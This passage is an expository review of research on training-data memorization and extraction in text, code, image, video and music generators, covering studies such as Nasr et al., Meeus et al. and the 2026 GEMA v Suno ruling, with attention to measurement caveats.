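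A book's presence in the training data does not make it extractable. Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 1 65B and EleutherAI's open model Pythia 12B were all trained on Books3, but at a threshold of 1%, their coverage of *Harry Potter* was 90.9%, 25.5% and 0.4%, respectively. Pythia is much smaller than the other two, but the two Llama models are about the same size, and newer Llama models usually memorized more than older ones of similar size. For *The Alchemist*, coverage was 3.9% in DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8% in Qwen 2.5 72B, two Chinese models of similar size, compared with 49.1% in Llama. Their developers have not said whether they used Books3, so the two Chinese models may have been trained on fewer copies of the novel or only on quotations from it.

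Commercial models differ just as widely. Ahmed and colleagues recovered almost all of *Harry Potter* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 4.0% of it from GPT-4.1, though they used different settings for each model.

Some passages turn up in nearly every model. The seven largest models in the 200-book study all memorized the same two parts of *Beloved*, both of which contain famous lines that many websites quote. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found much broader agreement among commercial models. It tested fine-tuned versions (ones given some additional training) of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 copyrighted books. The three models' reproduction rates across the books had a correlation of at least 0.90, and the models reproduced largely the same parts of each book.

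This points to shared training data, which could be web quotations or complete copies. The researchers searched two collections of web text with over eight trillion tokens between them. About 61% of the copied runs of words, and 90% of those longer than 150 words, were in neither collection. Of the 81 books, 80 were in Books3 or LibGen, another pirate library. The search required exact matches, so it would have missed web copies with different punctuation. Even so, complete copies are the more likely source because the long runs are hard to find on the web.

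Liu and colleagues report that a model could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book, but their measure is much looser than the one used in the 200-book study. They generated 100 outputs for each excerpt and counted every word of the book that fell in a matching run of at least five words. In the larger of their two main experiments, average coverage was 48.5%. Runs of five to nine words supplied about three-quarters of that, and runs of 50 words or more only 5.6%. Short runs can be ordinary phrases, although the researchers' controls indicate that chance alone would produce much less coverage. For a few books, the long runs covered too much of the text to be chance matches. In GPT-4o, they covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

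### Code models against text models

In *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2024) used the same kind of test to measure memorization in code and text models. They expected code models to memorize more because code is more structured, but the code models memorized less.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues took their text samples from a public competition on extracting training data. The organizers had taken 150-token passages that appeared at least five times in the Pile, an open collection of web pages, books, papers and code. They kept a passage only if GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model trained on the Pile, could complete the last 50 tokens from the first 100. For code, Al-Kaswan and colleagues applied a similar filter to Python files with at least five copies on GitHub, using CodeGen-2B-Mono, a Python model from Salesforce, to select 1,000 samples. They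 then gave each model only the middle 50 tokens of a sample and checked whether greedy decoding produced the last 50 exactly.

The largest code model, with 16 billion parameters, reproduced 47.1% of the code samples, while Pythia 6.9B, a text model less than half its size, reproduced 72.8% of the text samples. The samples included only passages that another model had already completed from a longer prompt, so these rates are far higher than the share of all training data that either model would reproduce.

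The researchers offer two explanations. The first is that the text samples were fairer, because the competition's organizers had made sure that each text prefix had only one continuation in the Pile. Nobody could do this for the code, because several developers had not published their training data. Many Python files may share the same opening lines and then diverge, so a model could continue with real code from another training file and still fail the test. The second is that code's regular structure lets a model predict much of it without memorizing particular files.

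A second problem with unknown training data is that some of the code models may not have trained on the samples. In the text tests, the largest GPT-2 model, which did not train on the Pile, reproduced 1.8% of the samples, while a Pythia model of about the same size that did train on it reproduced 49.7%. A code model with a low score could also have memorized many files that were not in the test.

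The shorter prompt may also have hurt code more than text. With 100 tokens of context, the two models used for selection could complete all of their own samples. With 50 tokens, GPT-Neo 1.3B completed 45.6% of the text, while CodeGen-2B-Mono completed 30.3% of the code. A line of code often depends on a name defined much further up, so halving the context could remove the information needed to complete it. If so, the code models might have memorized just as much as the text models, and the gap would reflect how much can be extracted with short prompts.

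#### One model at three stages of training

The CodeGen models allow a cleaner comparison. Salesforce trained them first on the Pile, then on code in several programming languages, and finally on Python alone. Al-Kaswan and colleagues tested the version with about 2.8 billion parameters after each stage, with these results:

| Training so far | Code samples reproduced | Text samples reproduced |
|---|---|---|
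| The Pile | 7.7% | 57.5% |
| The Pile, then several programming languages | 20.4% | 31.0% |
| The Pile, then several programming languages, then Python | 30.3% | 20.2% |

The architecture and size stayed the same, so the training data must account for the change. After the first stage, the share of text samples the model reproduced was over seven times the share of code samples, but after the last stage the code share was larger. The code column somewhat exaggerates the final rise because the researchers used the final model to select the code samples, though this does not affect the text column. The fall in the text column may overstate how much the model forgot, since a passage can remain in the weights even when a prompt no longer produces it.

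### Which kinds of code recur

Al-Kaswan and colleagues sorted their 1,000 code samples by purpose. Most contained ordinary program logic, but 135 consisted mainly of dictionaries or similar data structures. A Python dictionary stores paired items, such as country names and their dialing codes.

The largest CodeGen model reproduced 69% of these data samples and 44% of the program logic. The smallest Python version, with about 350 million parameters, reproduced 38% of the data samples but only 6% of the program logic. Data made up only 13.5% of the samples but half of what that model reproduced.

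The researchers suggest that dictionaries are hard to generalize about, so a model has to memorize them. A model can often work out the rest of a function that loops through a shopping basket and adds up the prices from its first few lines, but it can't work out the eleventh entry in a table of dialing codes from the first ten. A copied table is therefore better evidence of memorization than a copied loop, unless the table is so common that any model would know it.

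The largest model also reproduced seven of the 13 license samples, though 13 is too few to give a reliable rate. GPT-2 could reproduce the complete MIT and Creative Commons licenses. Programmers paste these licenses into thousands of projects, so repetition probably explains more here than the difficulty of predicting legal prose. Such copies are mostly harmless, but some of the extracted samples also contained names, email addresses and login keys.

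### Code that behaves the same but reads differently

A model can also reproduce what a function does without reproducing its text, which Meeus and colleagues call functional memorization. To count, the model's version must behave like the original on at least 80% of test inputs, and a reference model, a similar one not trained on that data, must fail the same test. The two texts must also have a BLEU score below 0.75, to exclude near-verbatim copies.

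Retraining a large model once for every function is impractical, so the researchers used models whose developers had released checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. For the 7- and 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 models, the reference was a checkpoint from before a late stage of training and the target was one from after it. StarCoder, with 15 billion parameters, is StarCoderBase with extra training on Python, so StarCoderBase served as its reference. For CrystalCoder, with 7 billion parameters, they compared an earlier checkpoint with the finished model.

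The researchers took functions of 10 to 50 lines from the data used in the later stage. A language model then selected those with logic that an owner might want to protect, such as a company's hard-coded business rules. This gave 5,000 functions for most datasets and fewer for Rust and Go. Each model received the function's name and inputs and up to 250 tokens of the preceding code, but no description of what the function should do. It then completed the function using greedy decoding.

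#### How the agents test behavior

Most real functions do not run on their own. They may need other packages, a file or an online service. The researchers therefore gave each case to Claude Code, a coding agent, which is a language model that can write and run programs. It built a small environment with stand-ins for the missing parts and ran the original function and both models' versions in it.

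A result counts only if the original function runs on at least eight different inputs that together exercise at least 80% of its lines and produce at least two different outputs. Without the last rule, a function that always returned zero could match another by accident. The agents reached a conclusion for about 90% of functions, compared with 12.8% for a method without agents. Each case took an average of two minutes for Python and five for Rust.

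The function mentioned earlier that scored 0.8 on behavior contained specific values for a list of cities. OLMo 3 32B wrote a function with the same values but a completely different structure. Its mismatches with the original were minor, such as returning zero where the original reported an error, while the reference model's version matched the original on no inputs. General programming skill would not supply those values, so this is strong evidence of memorization.

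#### The rates

Across all models and languages, 0.3% to 3.4% of the selected functions were functionally memorized. OLMo 3 32B had the highest rates, from 1.0% to 3.4%. Its rates were highest in Rust and C and about half as high in Java and Go. The 7-billion-parameter version ranged from 0.7% to 2.8%. StarCoder and CrystalCoder ranged from 0.3% to 0.5%, which the researchers suggest is because these weaker models write fewer working functions. StarCoder's figure may also be low because its reference model had already trained on the same Python files, so the comparison could detect only what the extra training added.

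Near-verbatim memorization, defined as a BLEU score of at least 0.75 for the target and a lower score for the reference, affected 0.3% to 1.0% of functions. Comparing text and comparing behavior mostly identified different functions. For OLMo 3 32B, the text comparison missed 92.2% of the functions that behaved like the original. Of the functions with closely matching text, 66.9% did not behave the same, often because the match was in comments or standard code around the logic.

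A company that wants to know whether a model leaks its pricing rules needs to test how the generated code behaves. In a dispute over copied text, a function can be a copy even if it doesn't run. Results from the functional test also need more caution because, as Meeus and colleagues acknowledge, the target model had trained on much other code since the reference checkpoint and may simply have become better at programming. Choosing functions with unusual rules and withholding the description reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

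Asking a language model whether two functions do the same thing takes less work than running them. The best model found 68% of the matching Python functions and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, while measures of text similarity found 26% to 29% at the same error rate. But only about 2% of the functions matched, so in a set of 5,000, the model would find about 68 of the 100 true matches and wrongly flag 49 other functions. It is therefore more useful for choosing which functions to run than for producing a final count.

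### Why the comparison needs a reference model

On CraneCode, a set of rewritten Python code, OLMo 3 32B has a near-verbatim rate of 1.6% for the target and 1.2% for the reference. Without the reference to compare against, most of the 1.6% would wrongly count as memorization from CraneCode.

Meeus and colleagues report 0.5%, rather than the 0.4% difference between the two rates, because they count the individual functions that only the target could complete. In a set of 5,000, the target completed about 80 functions and the reference about 60, with roughly 55 in common. That leaves about 25 that only the target completed, or 0.5% of the set. Subtracting the rates gives a lower figure because it also deducts the handful of functions that only the reference completed.

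The reference model provides the baseline here, as unseen passages do in the calibrated Wikipedia test by Cooper and colleagues. This test compares two models on the same functions, rather than one model on two sets of passages. That suits code, where it is hard to find new functions that are as predictable as the old ones. However, the test excludes any function that the reference model had already memorized from another copy. The 0.5% therefore measures what training on CraneCode added, and could be well below the total that the model has memorized.

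Baselines also differ between text and code. With greedy decoding, OLMo 2 32B reproduced 1.62% of Wikipedia passages nearly verbatim, almost the same as OLMo 3's 1.6% for CraneCode. But the rate for unseen Wikipedia passages was close to zero, while the reference rate for code was 1.2%. For Rust, the reference completed up to 4.3% of functions. Some of the reference's completions come from earlier memorization, since programmers copy each other's code and many of the files also appeared in earlier training data. The rest are code that a capable model can predict. The similar raw rates therefore don't establish that the two models memorized text and code equally.

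### Filters that block matching code

A filter compares a model's output with an index of known code and blocks any matches. It can keep a long exact copy from reaching the user, but it doesn't change the model's weights. Al-Kaswan and colleagues note that Copilot's filter is fairly easy to bypass, as the *Quake* function with French variable names had already shown.

Functional memorization is harder for such filters to catch, because the model may restructure the code even when the user doesn't ask it to. Meeus and colleagues did not test a commercial filter, but one that looks for long runs of matching text would find little to match in the cities function, whose BLEU score was 0.26. Making the filter more sensitive would block more standard code that programmers write independently. Testing the behavior of every suggestion would take minutes, which is far too long for a tool that completes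 code as somebody types.

Developers can instead train a model to stop producing particular functions. Meeus and colleagues tried two methods, and both made the models somewhat worse at writing code. The better method taught the model to prefer a rewritten version of each function with the same behavior, so the text changes but the logic remains available.

Training a model to refuse can also hide memorization. In the book experiments by Liu and colleagues, the original Llama 3.1 405B readily reproduced copyrighted books, while the version Meta had trained to follow instructions reproduced hardly more than would be expected by chance. Most of the copying returned after some further training on novels by a different author.

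## What has been extracted from image and video models

Because diffusion models give no usable probability for a particular image, researchers generate large numbers of images and look for copies among them. The number of copies they find depends heavily on which captions they try and how they decide what counts as a copy.

### The first large extraction study

Nasr and colleagues set the pattern in 2023 with Stable Diffusion v1.4, an open image generator with 890 million parameters that had trained on 160 million captioned images. Their search had four steps:

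1. They looked for images that appeared many times in the training set. Comparing every pair pixel by pixel would have taken too much computing, so they used CLIP, a neural network that represents images and text as lists of numbers, to reduce each picture from 786,432 color values to 512 numbers. They kept the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images.
2. They generated 500 pictures for each caption, for a total of 175 million.
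3. They flagged a caption if at least ten of its 500 pictures were nearly identical to one another. This step did not use the training images.
4. They compared the flagged pictures with the training images and counted a copy if the pixel distance was no more than 0.15.

The distance threshold identified 94 copies. The researchers also inspected the 1,000 highest-ranked pictures by eye and found 13 near-copies that the threshold had missed, for a total of 107. But the preprint gives the total as 109, and later papers repeat that figure. The copies shown in the paper are all within a distance of 0.05 of the originals. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02.

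Photographs of a recognizable person made up 58% of the extracted images, products for sale 17%, and logos or posters 14%. About a third of the images had a copyright notice that restricted their use.

The researchers repeated the search on Imagen, Google's 2-billion-parameter model, but used only the 1,000 most duplicated prompts. They found 23 copies, or 2.3%, and concluded that Imagen memorizes much more than Stable Diffusion. That comparison is weak because the top 1,000 prompts are more heavily duplicated than the top 350,000. If most of Stable Diffusion's 107 copies came from its own top 1,000, its rate there would be higher than Imagen's.

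A second test, on the training images least like any others, supports the researchers' conclusion better. Imagen reproduced three of the 500 images they tried, and each of those three appeared only once in its training data. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of the 10,000 they tried.

### Why 107 copies do not give a rate

The researchers chose the 350,000 images that Stable Diffusion was most likely to copy, so the resulting rate of about 0.03% (107 of 350,000) is not the share of the training set that it memorized.

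The extractable share of the whole training set could be higher than 0.03%, even though most images have fewer duplicates than those tested, because the search may not have caught every copy. The researchers designed it to avoid false alarms, so they would not have flagged a copy that appeared in only nine of the 500 pictures. The search could also miss a copied face or sofa in a picture that otherwise varied. Prompts other than the captions they tried might also produce copies.

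Webster found more copies with much less computation. When Stable Diffusion reproduces a memorized image, a picture with clear edges often appears after a single denoising step, while an ordinary prompt gives only a blur. Webster used this difference to score the captions of 2 million highly duplicated images, then examined the 30,000 that scored as most likely to produce copies. The search found 71 copies of the caption's own image, 37 copies of an image with a different caption, and 45 template copies, in which part of the picture varies.

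A more exhaustive search is possible with small models. Nasr and colleagues trained 16 diffusion models on random halves of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures, then generated about a million images without captions and compared them with every training image. They counted a copy only if the nearest training image was much closer than the next 50, because nearly all the matches found with a fixed distance threshold were blue skies or green landscapes. By this measure, they extracted 1,280 images, or 2.5% of the collection.

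Membership inference on similar models correctly identified 71% of training images, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The models had therefore retained information about far more images than the researchers could extract. These percentages do not apply to Stable Diffusion, because these models had small training sets, which are easier to memorize.

### The 1.88% estimate

*Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022) reports a much higher figure for Stable Diffusion. The researchers drew 9,000 random captions from a set of 12 million training images, generated one picture for each caption, and searched the same set for the closest match. About 170 pictures, or 1.88%, had an SSCD similarity above 0.5 to their closest match.

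The 1.88% is over 60 times the 0.03% from the other study, but the two figures measure different things. The 1.88% is a share of generated pictures, including those that copy only an object or a background. Its threshold of 0.5 is also lower than the usual 0.7 or 0.75. None of the matches was with the image that belonged to the caption, so a search that checked only that image would have found nothing.

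The captions were drawn at random from a set of 12 million images, not from everything Stable Diffusion had trained on. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni, 2025) reports that these images came from the final rounds of training and that a typical one had about 11 duplicates.

The researchers call 1.88% an underestimate because they searched less than 0.6% of the training data. However, the highest similarity score from 12 million comparisons could exceed 0.5 by chance. A baseline of unseen images would show whether this happens.

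### Copies from ordinary prompts

Most extraction studies use captions from the training set, which few users would type. Yarkoni and colleagues instead collected 108 short product descriptions, such as "area rug" and "unisex t-shirt", from shopping websites. They added words such as "floral" or "galaxy" and generated 11,400 pictures with Stable Diffusion v1.4. Forty-three of the descriptions produced at least one template copy, and the researchers identified 67 different templates.

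The cause is probably how these websites make their pictures. A print-on-demand shop photographs one person in a plain shirt, then uses software to paste thousands of designs onto the photograph. The training data can therefore contain many pictures that are identical except for the design. The prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" produced a real person's face, although a user would reasonably assume the face was invented.

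To estimate how often this happens by accident, the researchers looked for their phrases in 1.8 million prompts that people had given Stable Diffusion and found 818 matches, or about 0.05%. Of 15 short prompts they selected from these, seven produced a template copy. Other kinds of prompt may also trigger copies, so 0.05% is not an upper limit on accidental copying.

### Newer image models

Much of the research still uses Stable Diffusion v1.4, a model from 2022. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Dori*, describe it as the only model with a comprehensive public set of prompts known to trigger copies.

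Even that set has problems. Webster labeled 345 of its 500 prompts as producing copies. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) found that some of the 500 prompts produce copies only with particular starting noise, while others produce badly degraded pictures or match the wrong training image. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) kept only 70 whole-image copies and 24 template copies after removing duplicates and mismatched captions.

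Kim and No report that exact copying largely disappears in Stable Diffusion v2.1, and they suggest that the reason is a change in how the model pads short prompts. Version 1.4 extends every short prompt to 77 tokens by repeating the marker that ends the prompt. The text encoder uses that marker to summarize the whole prompt, so the image generator receives dozens of near-identical summaries.

Their experiments on version 1.4 support this explanation. When they blanked out the encoder's output for the words of the prompt, the pictures still resembled the originals, with an SSCD score of 0.42. The score fell to 0.04 when they kept only the output for the words. But Stability AI, the developer, had also removed many duplicate images before training version 2, so the padding may explain only part of the improvement.

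Template copies have been more persistent. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) reports average SSCD scores of 0.78 for version 1.4 and 0.74 for version 2.0 on prompts known to trigger these copies, compared with about 0.07 for ordinary prompts.

Yarkoni and colleagues also took phrases that had drawn memorized images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tried them on three newer models: Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flux-Schnell and Midjourney v6.1. They found some template copies in each, though fewer than in version 1.4, and gave no rates. Because they had chosen the phrases using version 1.4, the test could miss other images that the newer models memorized. Stable Diffusion 3.5 no longer reproduced one beach-towel photograph, but its pictures still showed a person in a pose recognizable from the original. Kim and No note that nobody has systematically examined Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX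 for memorization.

Customized versions of a model can also copy the images used to customize them. Many users download LoRAs, small sets of additional weights that teach an image model a particular character or style. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used SSCD scores to measure how closely outputs resembled the LoRAs' training images. For LoRAs trained on celebrity portraits, the score was 0.93 with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.84 with the newer SDXL. Removing duplicates from the LoRA training data reduced these scores to 0.53 and 0.56. People who download a LoRA usually can't compare its outputs with its training images because creators rarely release those images.

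### Copies that remain after apparent removal

Some methods try to remove a memorized image by pruning, which sets selected weights to zero. Kowalczuk and colleagues tested two of these methods, NeMo and Wanda, on Stable Diffusion v1.4. They counted an image as still memorized if at least one of ten generated pictures had an SSCD score above 0.7.

The usual prompts reproduced 98% of the images before pruning, 20% after pruning with NeMo, and none after pruning with Wanda. Instead of using prompts, the researchers then directly adjusted the numbers that the text encoder passes to the image generator. They made 50 small adjustments per image, each improving the model's reconstruction of that image. With these inputs, the model reproduced 99% of the images after NeMo and 72% after Wanda.

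With enough adjustments, this technique could make a model produce almost any picture, so the researchers also tried it on training images the model had not memorized. Fifty adjustments reproduced almost none of them, and reproducing them reliably took more than 500. The difference between memorized and unmemorized images is strong evidence that the pruned models still held the memorized ones.

This method requires the model's weights and a copy of the image, so an outsider could not easily use it to discover an unknown image. It is better evidence of what the model has stored than of what an ordinary user could extract. But it means that the developer of an open model can't rely on failed prompts as proof that an image has been removed. Kowalczuk and colleagues got better results by further training the entire model against such adjusted inputs.

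Other defenses act during image generation and leave the model's weights unchanged. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Broken Memories* that detecting and limiting unusually large changes between denoising steps reduced the memorization rate on Stable Diffusion v1.4 to 0.0%. This result applies when the defense is on, but anyone running an open model on their own computer can turn it off.

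### Finding the copied part of a picture

A single score for the whole picture can hide a small copied region. *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention* (2024) introduced the task of locating copied regions. Its method uses the model's attention, which determines how much each part of the picture depends on each token of the prompt. In the last denoising steps, copied regions depend unusually heavily on the token that marks the end of the prompt. Highlighting those regions produces a mask of the suspected copy.

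Gu and colleagues measure curvature, meaning how sharply the prompt's influence on denoising changes when the unfinished picture changes slightly. Near the end of generation, curvature rises much more for memorized images than for other images, and the high values stay in the same places from one step to the next. The researchers combine measurements from the last two steps to reduce random variation.

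In one set of template copies in their benchmark, 56.3% of the pixels belonged to copied regions, because a method that marked no pixels as copied would classify only the other 43.7% correctly.

*From Modes to Memories* also looks for copied regions, and its controls are useful because they are training images too. The method must therefore distinguish heavily memorized images from other training images, which is harder than distinguishing training images from new ones. But with only 24 template copies, one unusual image can noticeably change the results.

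Methods that mark a suspected copy within a generated image, such as a sofa in a room, can direct a defense at that region and leave the rest of the image unchanged. They need access to the model's internal calculations, and someone must still find the original image to confirm that the marked region is a copy.

### Copying in video

A video model can reproduce what a training video looks like, how things move in it, or both. For example, a generated dancer might have a new face and costume but repeat a real dancer's movements exactly. Copied movement can matter for privacy because the way a person walks can identify them.

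*Frame by Familiar Frame* (2024), an early study of copying by video diffusion models, treated copied content and motion together. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models*, separated them. For content, they compare every generated frame with every frame of the training video:

content score = highest SSCD similarity between any two frames

A video counts as copied content if this score is above 0.4. One matching frame is enough, and a still image from the training data can also match.

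For motion, the researchers calculate optical flow, which records the direction and speed at which each pixel moves between frames. They then compare the flow in the two videos:

motion score = highest average flow similarity over three consecutive frame changes

A score above 0.5 counts as copied motion. The researchers exclude still scenes and simple camera pans because these would otherwise match constantly. In a test against human judgments, this filter raised F1 (an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect) from 0.63 to 0.87.

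The main experiment used 500 captions from the most duplicated videos in WebVid-10M, a public collection that all four text-to-video models had trained on. The table gives the share of generated videos that counted as copies:

| Model | Copied content | Copied motion |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | 18.02% | 33.10% |
| LaVie | 20.21% | 25.25% |
| VideoCrafter1 | 3.81% | 19.25% |
| VideoCrafter2 | 3.93% | 22.68% |

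In all four models, copied motion was more common than copied content. ModelScope's two rates differ by about 15 percentage points, so at least 15% of its videos must have copied motion without copying content. A test that compared only the appearance of frames would have missed these videos.

Chen and colleagues also gave ModelScope prompts known to make Stable Diffusion copy images. In 15.40% of cases, the resulting video contained a copy of a training image. ModelScope is built on Stable Diffusion, so it may have inherited this memorization.

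RaMViD, which generates video without a text prompt, was trained on a much smaller collection, UCF-101, and had higher rates of copied content. Of the 1,000 videos it generated, 45% contained copied content and 23.75% contained copied motion.

These percentages don't measure how often memorization occurs in ordinary use, because the text prompts came from heavily duplicated material. The content threshold is also much looser than the usual 0.7 for images, and videos give more chances for a match. For example, two 16-frame clips have 256 pairs of frames to compare. Some motion matches may come from movements that many videos share, such as a flag waving in the wind.

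### Models with undisclosed training data

Midjourney does not disclose its image models' training data, but Webster found 15 copies in Midjourney v4 by manually trying about 100 prompts selected using Stable Diffusion. Eight of the 15 were template copies. A close match to a distinctive photograph is good evidence that the photograph, or a near-duplicate, was in the training data.

Failing to find a match is much weaker evidence than finding one. Outsiders can't identify the most duplicated images in a private collection, use its captions as prompts or search it for the original of a suspected copy. They can test only for images they already know about, so they haven't tested how much closed image models copy from private or licensed collections. Without the weights, they also can't use the method from *Finding Dori* to check whether a company has removed a memorized image or only blocked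 the prompts that produced it.

The same problem affects video models that are otherwise open. LaVie also trained on 25 million videos from a private collection, but Chen and colleagues could look only for copies from WebVid-10M, so LaVie's 20.21% rate excludes any copies from the private videos. The study did not test closed commercial video generators, so it gives no estimate of how often they copy content or motion.

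Someone who suspects that a company used their video can use membership inference to test whether a model was trained on it, although this does not show whether the model can reproduce the video. *VidLeaks* (2026) describes a method that needs only the video and the model's outputs. A separate program writes a caption for the video, and the tested model generates new videos from that caption. The method then scores the original by how closely the new videos resemble it and how consistent they are. A randomly chosen training video scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen video about 83% of the time for AnimateDiff and 97% for InstructVideo.

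## What has been extracted from music and speech models

Developers who audited their own music models found few copies or none. But in July 2026, a German court found that the commercial song generator Suno had memorized six well-known songs and reproduced them in its output. Both findings can be right, because most of the audits could detect only copied recordings, while Suno's output copied compositions. The people who tested Suno also used much more specific prompts than the auditors did.

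### Tests that continue a training recording

*MusicLM* describes a version of the prefix test used for text. The developers picked training examples at random, gave the model up to the first ten seconds of each, and had it generate the next five seconds with greedy decoding. They compared only the model's first-stage tokens, which it generates at 25 per second of audio, so an exact match required 125 identical tokens in a row. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples matched exactly.

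Different tokens can stand for similar sounds, so the developers also looked for approximate matches. They compared how often each token appeared in the generated and original sequences, treating tokens for similar sounds as nearly interchangeable. About 1% of the examples matched by this measure, and longer prompts produced more matches.

Many of these matches may not be memorization. The average five-second sequence had an entropy of 4.6 bits, equivalent to about 24 tokens used equally often. The closest matches averaged 1.0 bit, equivalent to two tokens used equally often. A held note or a steady drumbeat could produce such a sequence, and a model could continue it without having memorized the recording. The matching measure also ignores order, so it would count the same few sounds played in a different order as a match.

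To check for false positives, the developers paired generated sequences with continuations from other recordings and set a threshold that fewer than 0.01% of these mismatched pairs passed. But this doesn't show how many matches occur because the recording is predictable. For example, a held note is likely to continue in the same recording but unlikely to turn up in another one chosen at random. Running the same test on recordings from outside the training data would have given a better baseline.

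MusicGen's developers also prompted their model with excerpts from its training data. According to Modrzejewski and colleagues, the developers compared only the coarsest of the four tokens in each frame and counted both exact and partial matches. A partial match required at least 80% of these tokens to be identical at the same positions. A copy that started a fraction of a second late could fail this test because every token would be in the wrong position.

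*ChatMusician* (2024), which describes a language model that writes music as text notation, reports exact matches for 0.02% of sequences. Text notation involves no audio codec, so loss of sound detail cannot explain this low figure. But a test for exact matches would miss a melody that the model had moved to another key, since nearly every note would have a different name.

Another limitation of the MusicLM and MusicGen tests is that they compare the output only with the rest of the recording used as the prompt. If a model were prompted with one training song and reproduced part of another, neither test would count that as a copy.

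### Audits that search the training data

The developers of Stable Audio 2 and Stable Audio Open searched their whole training sets, using CLAP to choose which matches to listen to. They heard no copies from either model, even of the repeated recordings in Stable Audio 2's data.

YuE's developers measured similarity with a cover-song model and published only the distribution of scores. They set no threshold for a copy and did not report a listening test, so their audit gives no copying rate to compare with those from the other audits.

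*Generation or Replication* (Bralios, Wichern and colleagues, 2023) audited TANGO, a diffusion model that generates everyday sounds such as snoring or cheering from text descriptions. It counted a generated clip as a copy if the clip reproduced a complex pattern of sound almost identically. Steady noise and constant tones didn't count because a model can easily produce them without copying.

The researchers tested the released model, which was trained on about 45,000 clips, and two versions they trained themselves on 1,000 and 5,000 clips. They prompted each model with the captions of its training clips.

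| Training clips | Copies found |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | Over 90% of generated clips |
| 5,000 | 57 clips, or 1.1% |
| About 45,000 | About 5 to 10 per 10,000 training clips |

The small versions had smaller training sets than the released model, but the researchers trained them for as many steps, so they went over each clip many more times. Either difference could have increased copying.

The result for 5,000 clips also depends heavily on the detector. The researchers checked the 178 closest matches by mel-spectrogram similarity and the 178 closest by CLAP. Mel-spectrograms found 31 copies and CLAP found 28, with only two in common. Either method alone would have missed about half of the 57 copies.

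Bralios and colleagues also found 88 groups of duplicates in the full training set, containing 257 clips. Some were introductory sound effects that appeared in several YouTube videos. The released model did not reproduce any of these duplicates, so repetition does not always lead to copying. However, most of the groups were probably small, since they averaged about three clips each.

### Which detectors find copied music

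The Stable Audio and MusicLM audits are less reassuring because it isn't known whether their detectors work. Kim and colleagues tested this with MixAudio, a model they developed to generate stems, the separate instrument tracks that make up a song. MixAudio takes a short recording of an instrument as a prompt, and can also take a mix of a song's other instruments, called the context, which the new stem has to fit.

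The researchers generated 994 stems, half using inputs from the training data and half using inputs from songs the model had never seen. They used four detectors to search the training data for close matches. Two, their own musicDNA and an earlier model called CLEWS, compare compositions. The other two, CLAP and MERT, are general audio embeddings. The detectors flagged 171 stems. Three of the researchers listened to all of them, without knowing which detector had flagged each one, and confirmed 32 copies.

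In 31 of the 32 cases, the training data contained a second copy of the recording that supplied the prompt. MixAudio could have copied the music from the prompt instead of reproducing it from its weights, so these cases are poor evidence of memorization. They are still useful for testing detectors because the output closely matches a training recording. The researchers also applied the token tests from the MusicGen and MusicLM audits to the same 171 stems.

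| Detector | Stems flagged | Confirmed copies found, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| musicDNA | 59 | 29 |
| CLEWS | 60 | 22 |
| CLAP | 56 | 1 |
| MusicLM-style token test | 34 | 1 |
| MusicGen-style token test | 4 | 0 |

MERT also missed most of the copies. The composition detectors did best even though the copies matched the original recordings in sound as well as melody. CLAP responds mainly to timbre, the quality that makes a guitar sound different from a piano, so it tends to match unrelated parts played on similar instruments. The token tests can miss real copies because two clips that sound nearly the same can have different tokens.

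This comparison probably makes musicDNA look better than it is, because its developers ran the test and judged the copies themselves. People heard only stems selected by the four search methods, so a copy that all four missed would not lower any method's score. No stem copied a composition while sounding clearly different from the original, so the test does not show which detector would find a new performance of an existing song. CLAP may also do better on complete songs than on single instruments.

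#### What "none found" proves

Even so, an audit that relies on CLAP or matching tokens can easily miss rare copies. Suppose a detector finds each copy with a probability of 1 in 32, independently of the others. If a set of outputs contains ten copies, the chance of missing all of them is

(31/32)¹⁰ ≈ 0.73

or almost three in four. The real probability for Stable Audio is unknown, and its developers also listened to the closest matches. Their result is good evidence that the model does not copy constantly. The TANGO model trained on 1,000 clips did, and both detectors could identify its copies. It is much weaker evidence that the model never copies.

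A low copying rate also depends on the inputs. Apart from the 31 ambiguous cases, Kim and colleagues found one copy, in a stem generated from the same inputs the model had received in training. They regenerated the stem eight times from different random starting points, and the copy appeared every time. When they removed the context, it appeared in none of eight attempts. The other instruments in the context apparently identified the song closely enough for the model to reproduce the missing part.

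A full set of lyrics usually identifies one composition, while a caption such as "calm violin melody" fits thousands of recordings. MixAudio does not generate vocals, and Kim and colleagues expect that adding vocals and lyric prompts would produce copied compositions that did not appear in their audit.

### Six songs in *GEMA v Suno*

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and music publishers, sued Suno over Alphaville's "Forever Young" and "Big in Japan", Boney M.'s "Daddy Cool" and "Rasputin", the German pop hit "Atemlos durch die Nacht", and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". On 31 July 2026, a regional court in Munich ruled that versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno's model had memorized all six works and that the outputs infringed copyright (LG München I, 2026). The judgment is not yet final, according to the law firm CMS.

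Suno did not dispute that the songs were in its training data. GEMA's staff and lawyers had given the generator each song's original lyrics, title and general style, such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices". They did not specify the melody, chords or rhythm.

The court listened to the originals and the outputs and compared their scores. In "Forever Young", the melody of the generated verse differed from the original by a single ornamental note and avoided the expected final note in the same way. In "Big in Japan", every note of the verse melody had a counterpart in the output. The output for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" had the same key and tempo as the original and a nearly identical chorus melody.

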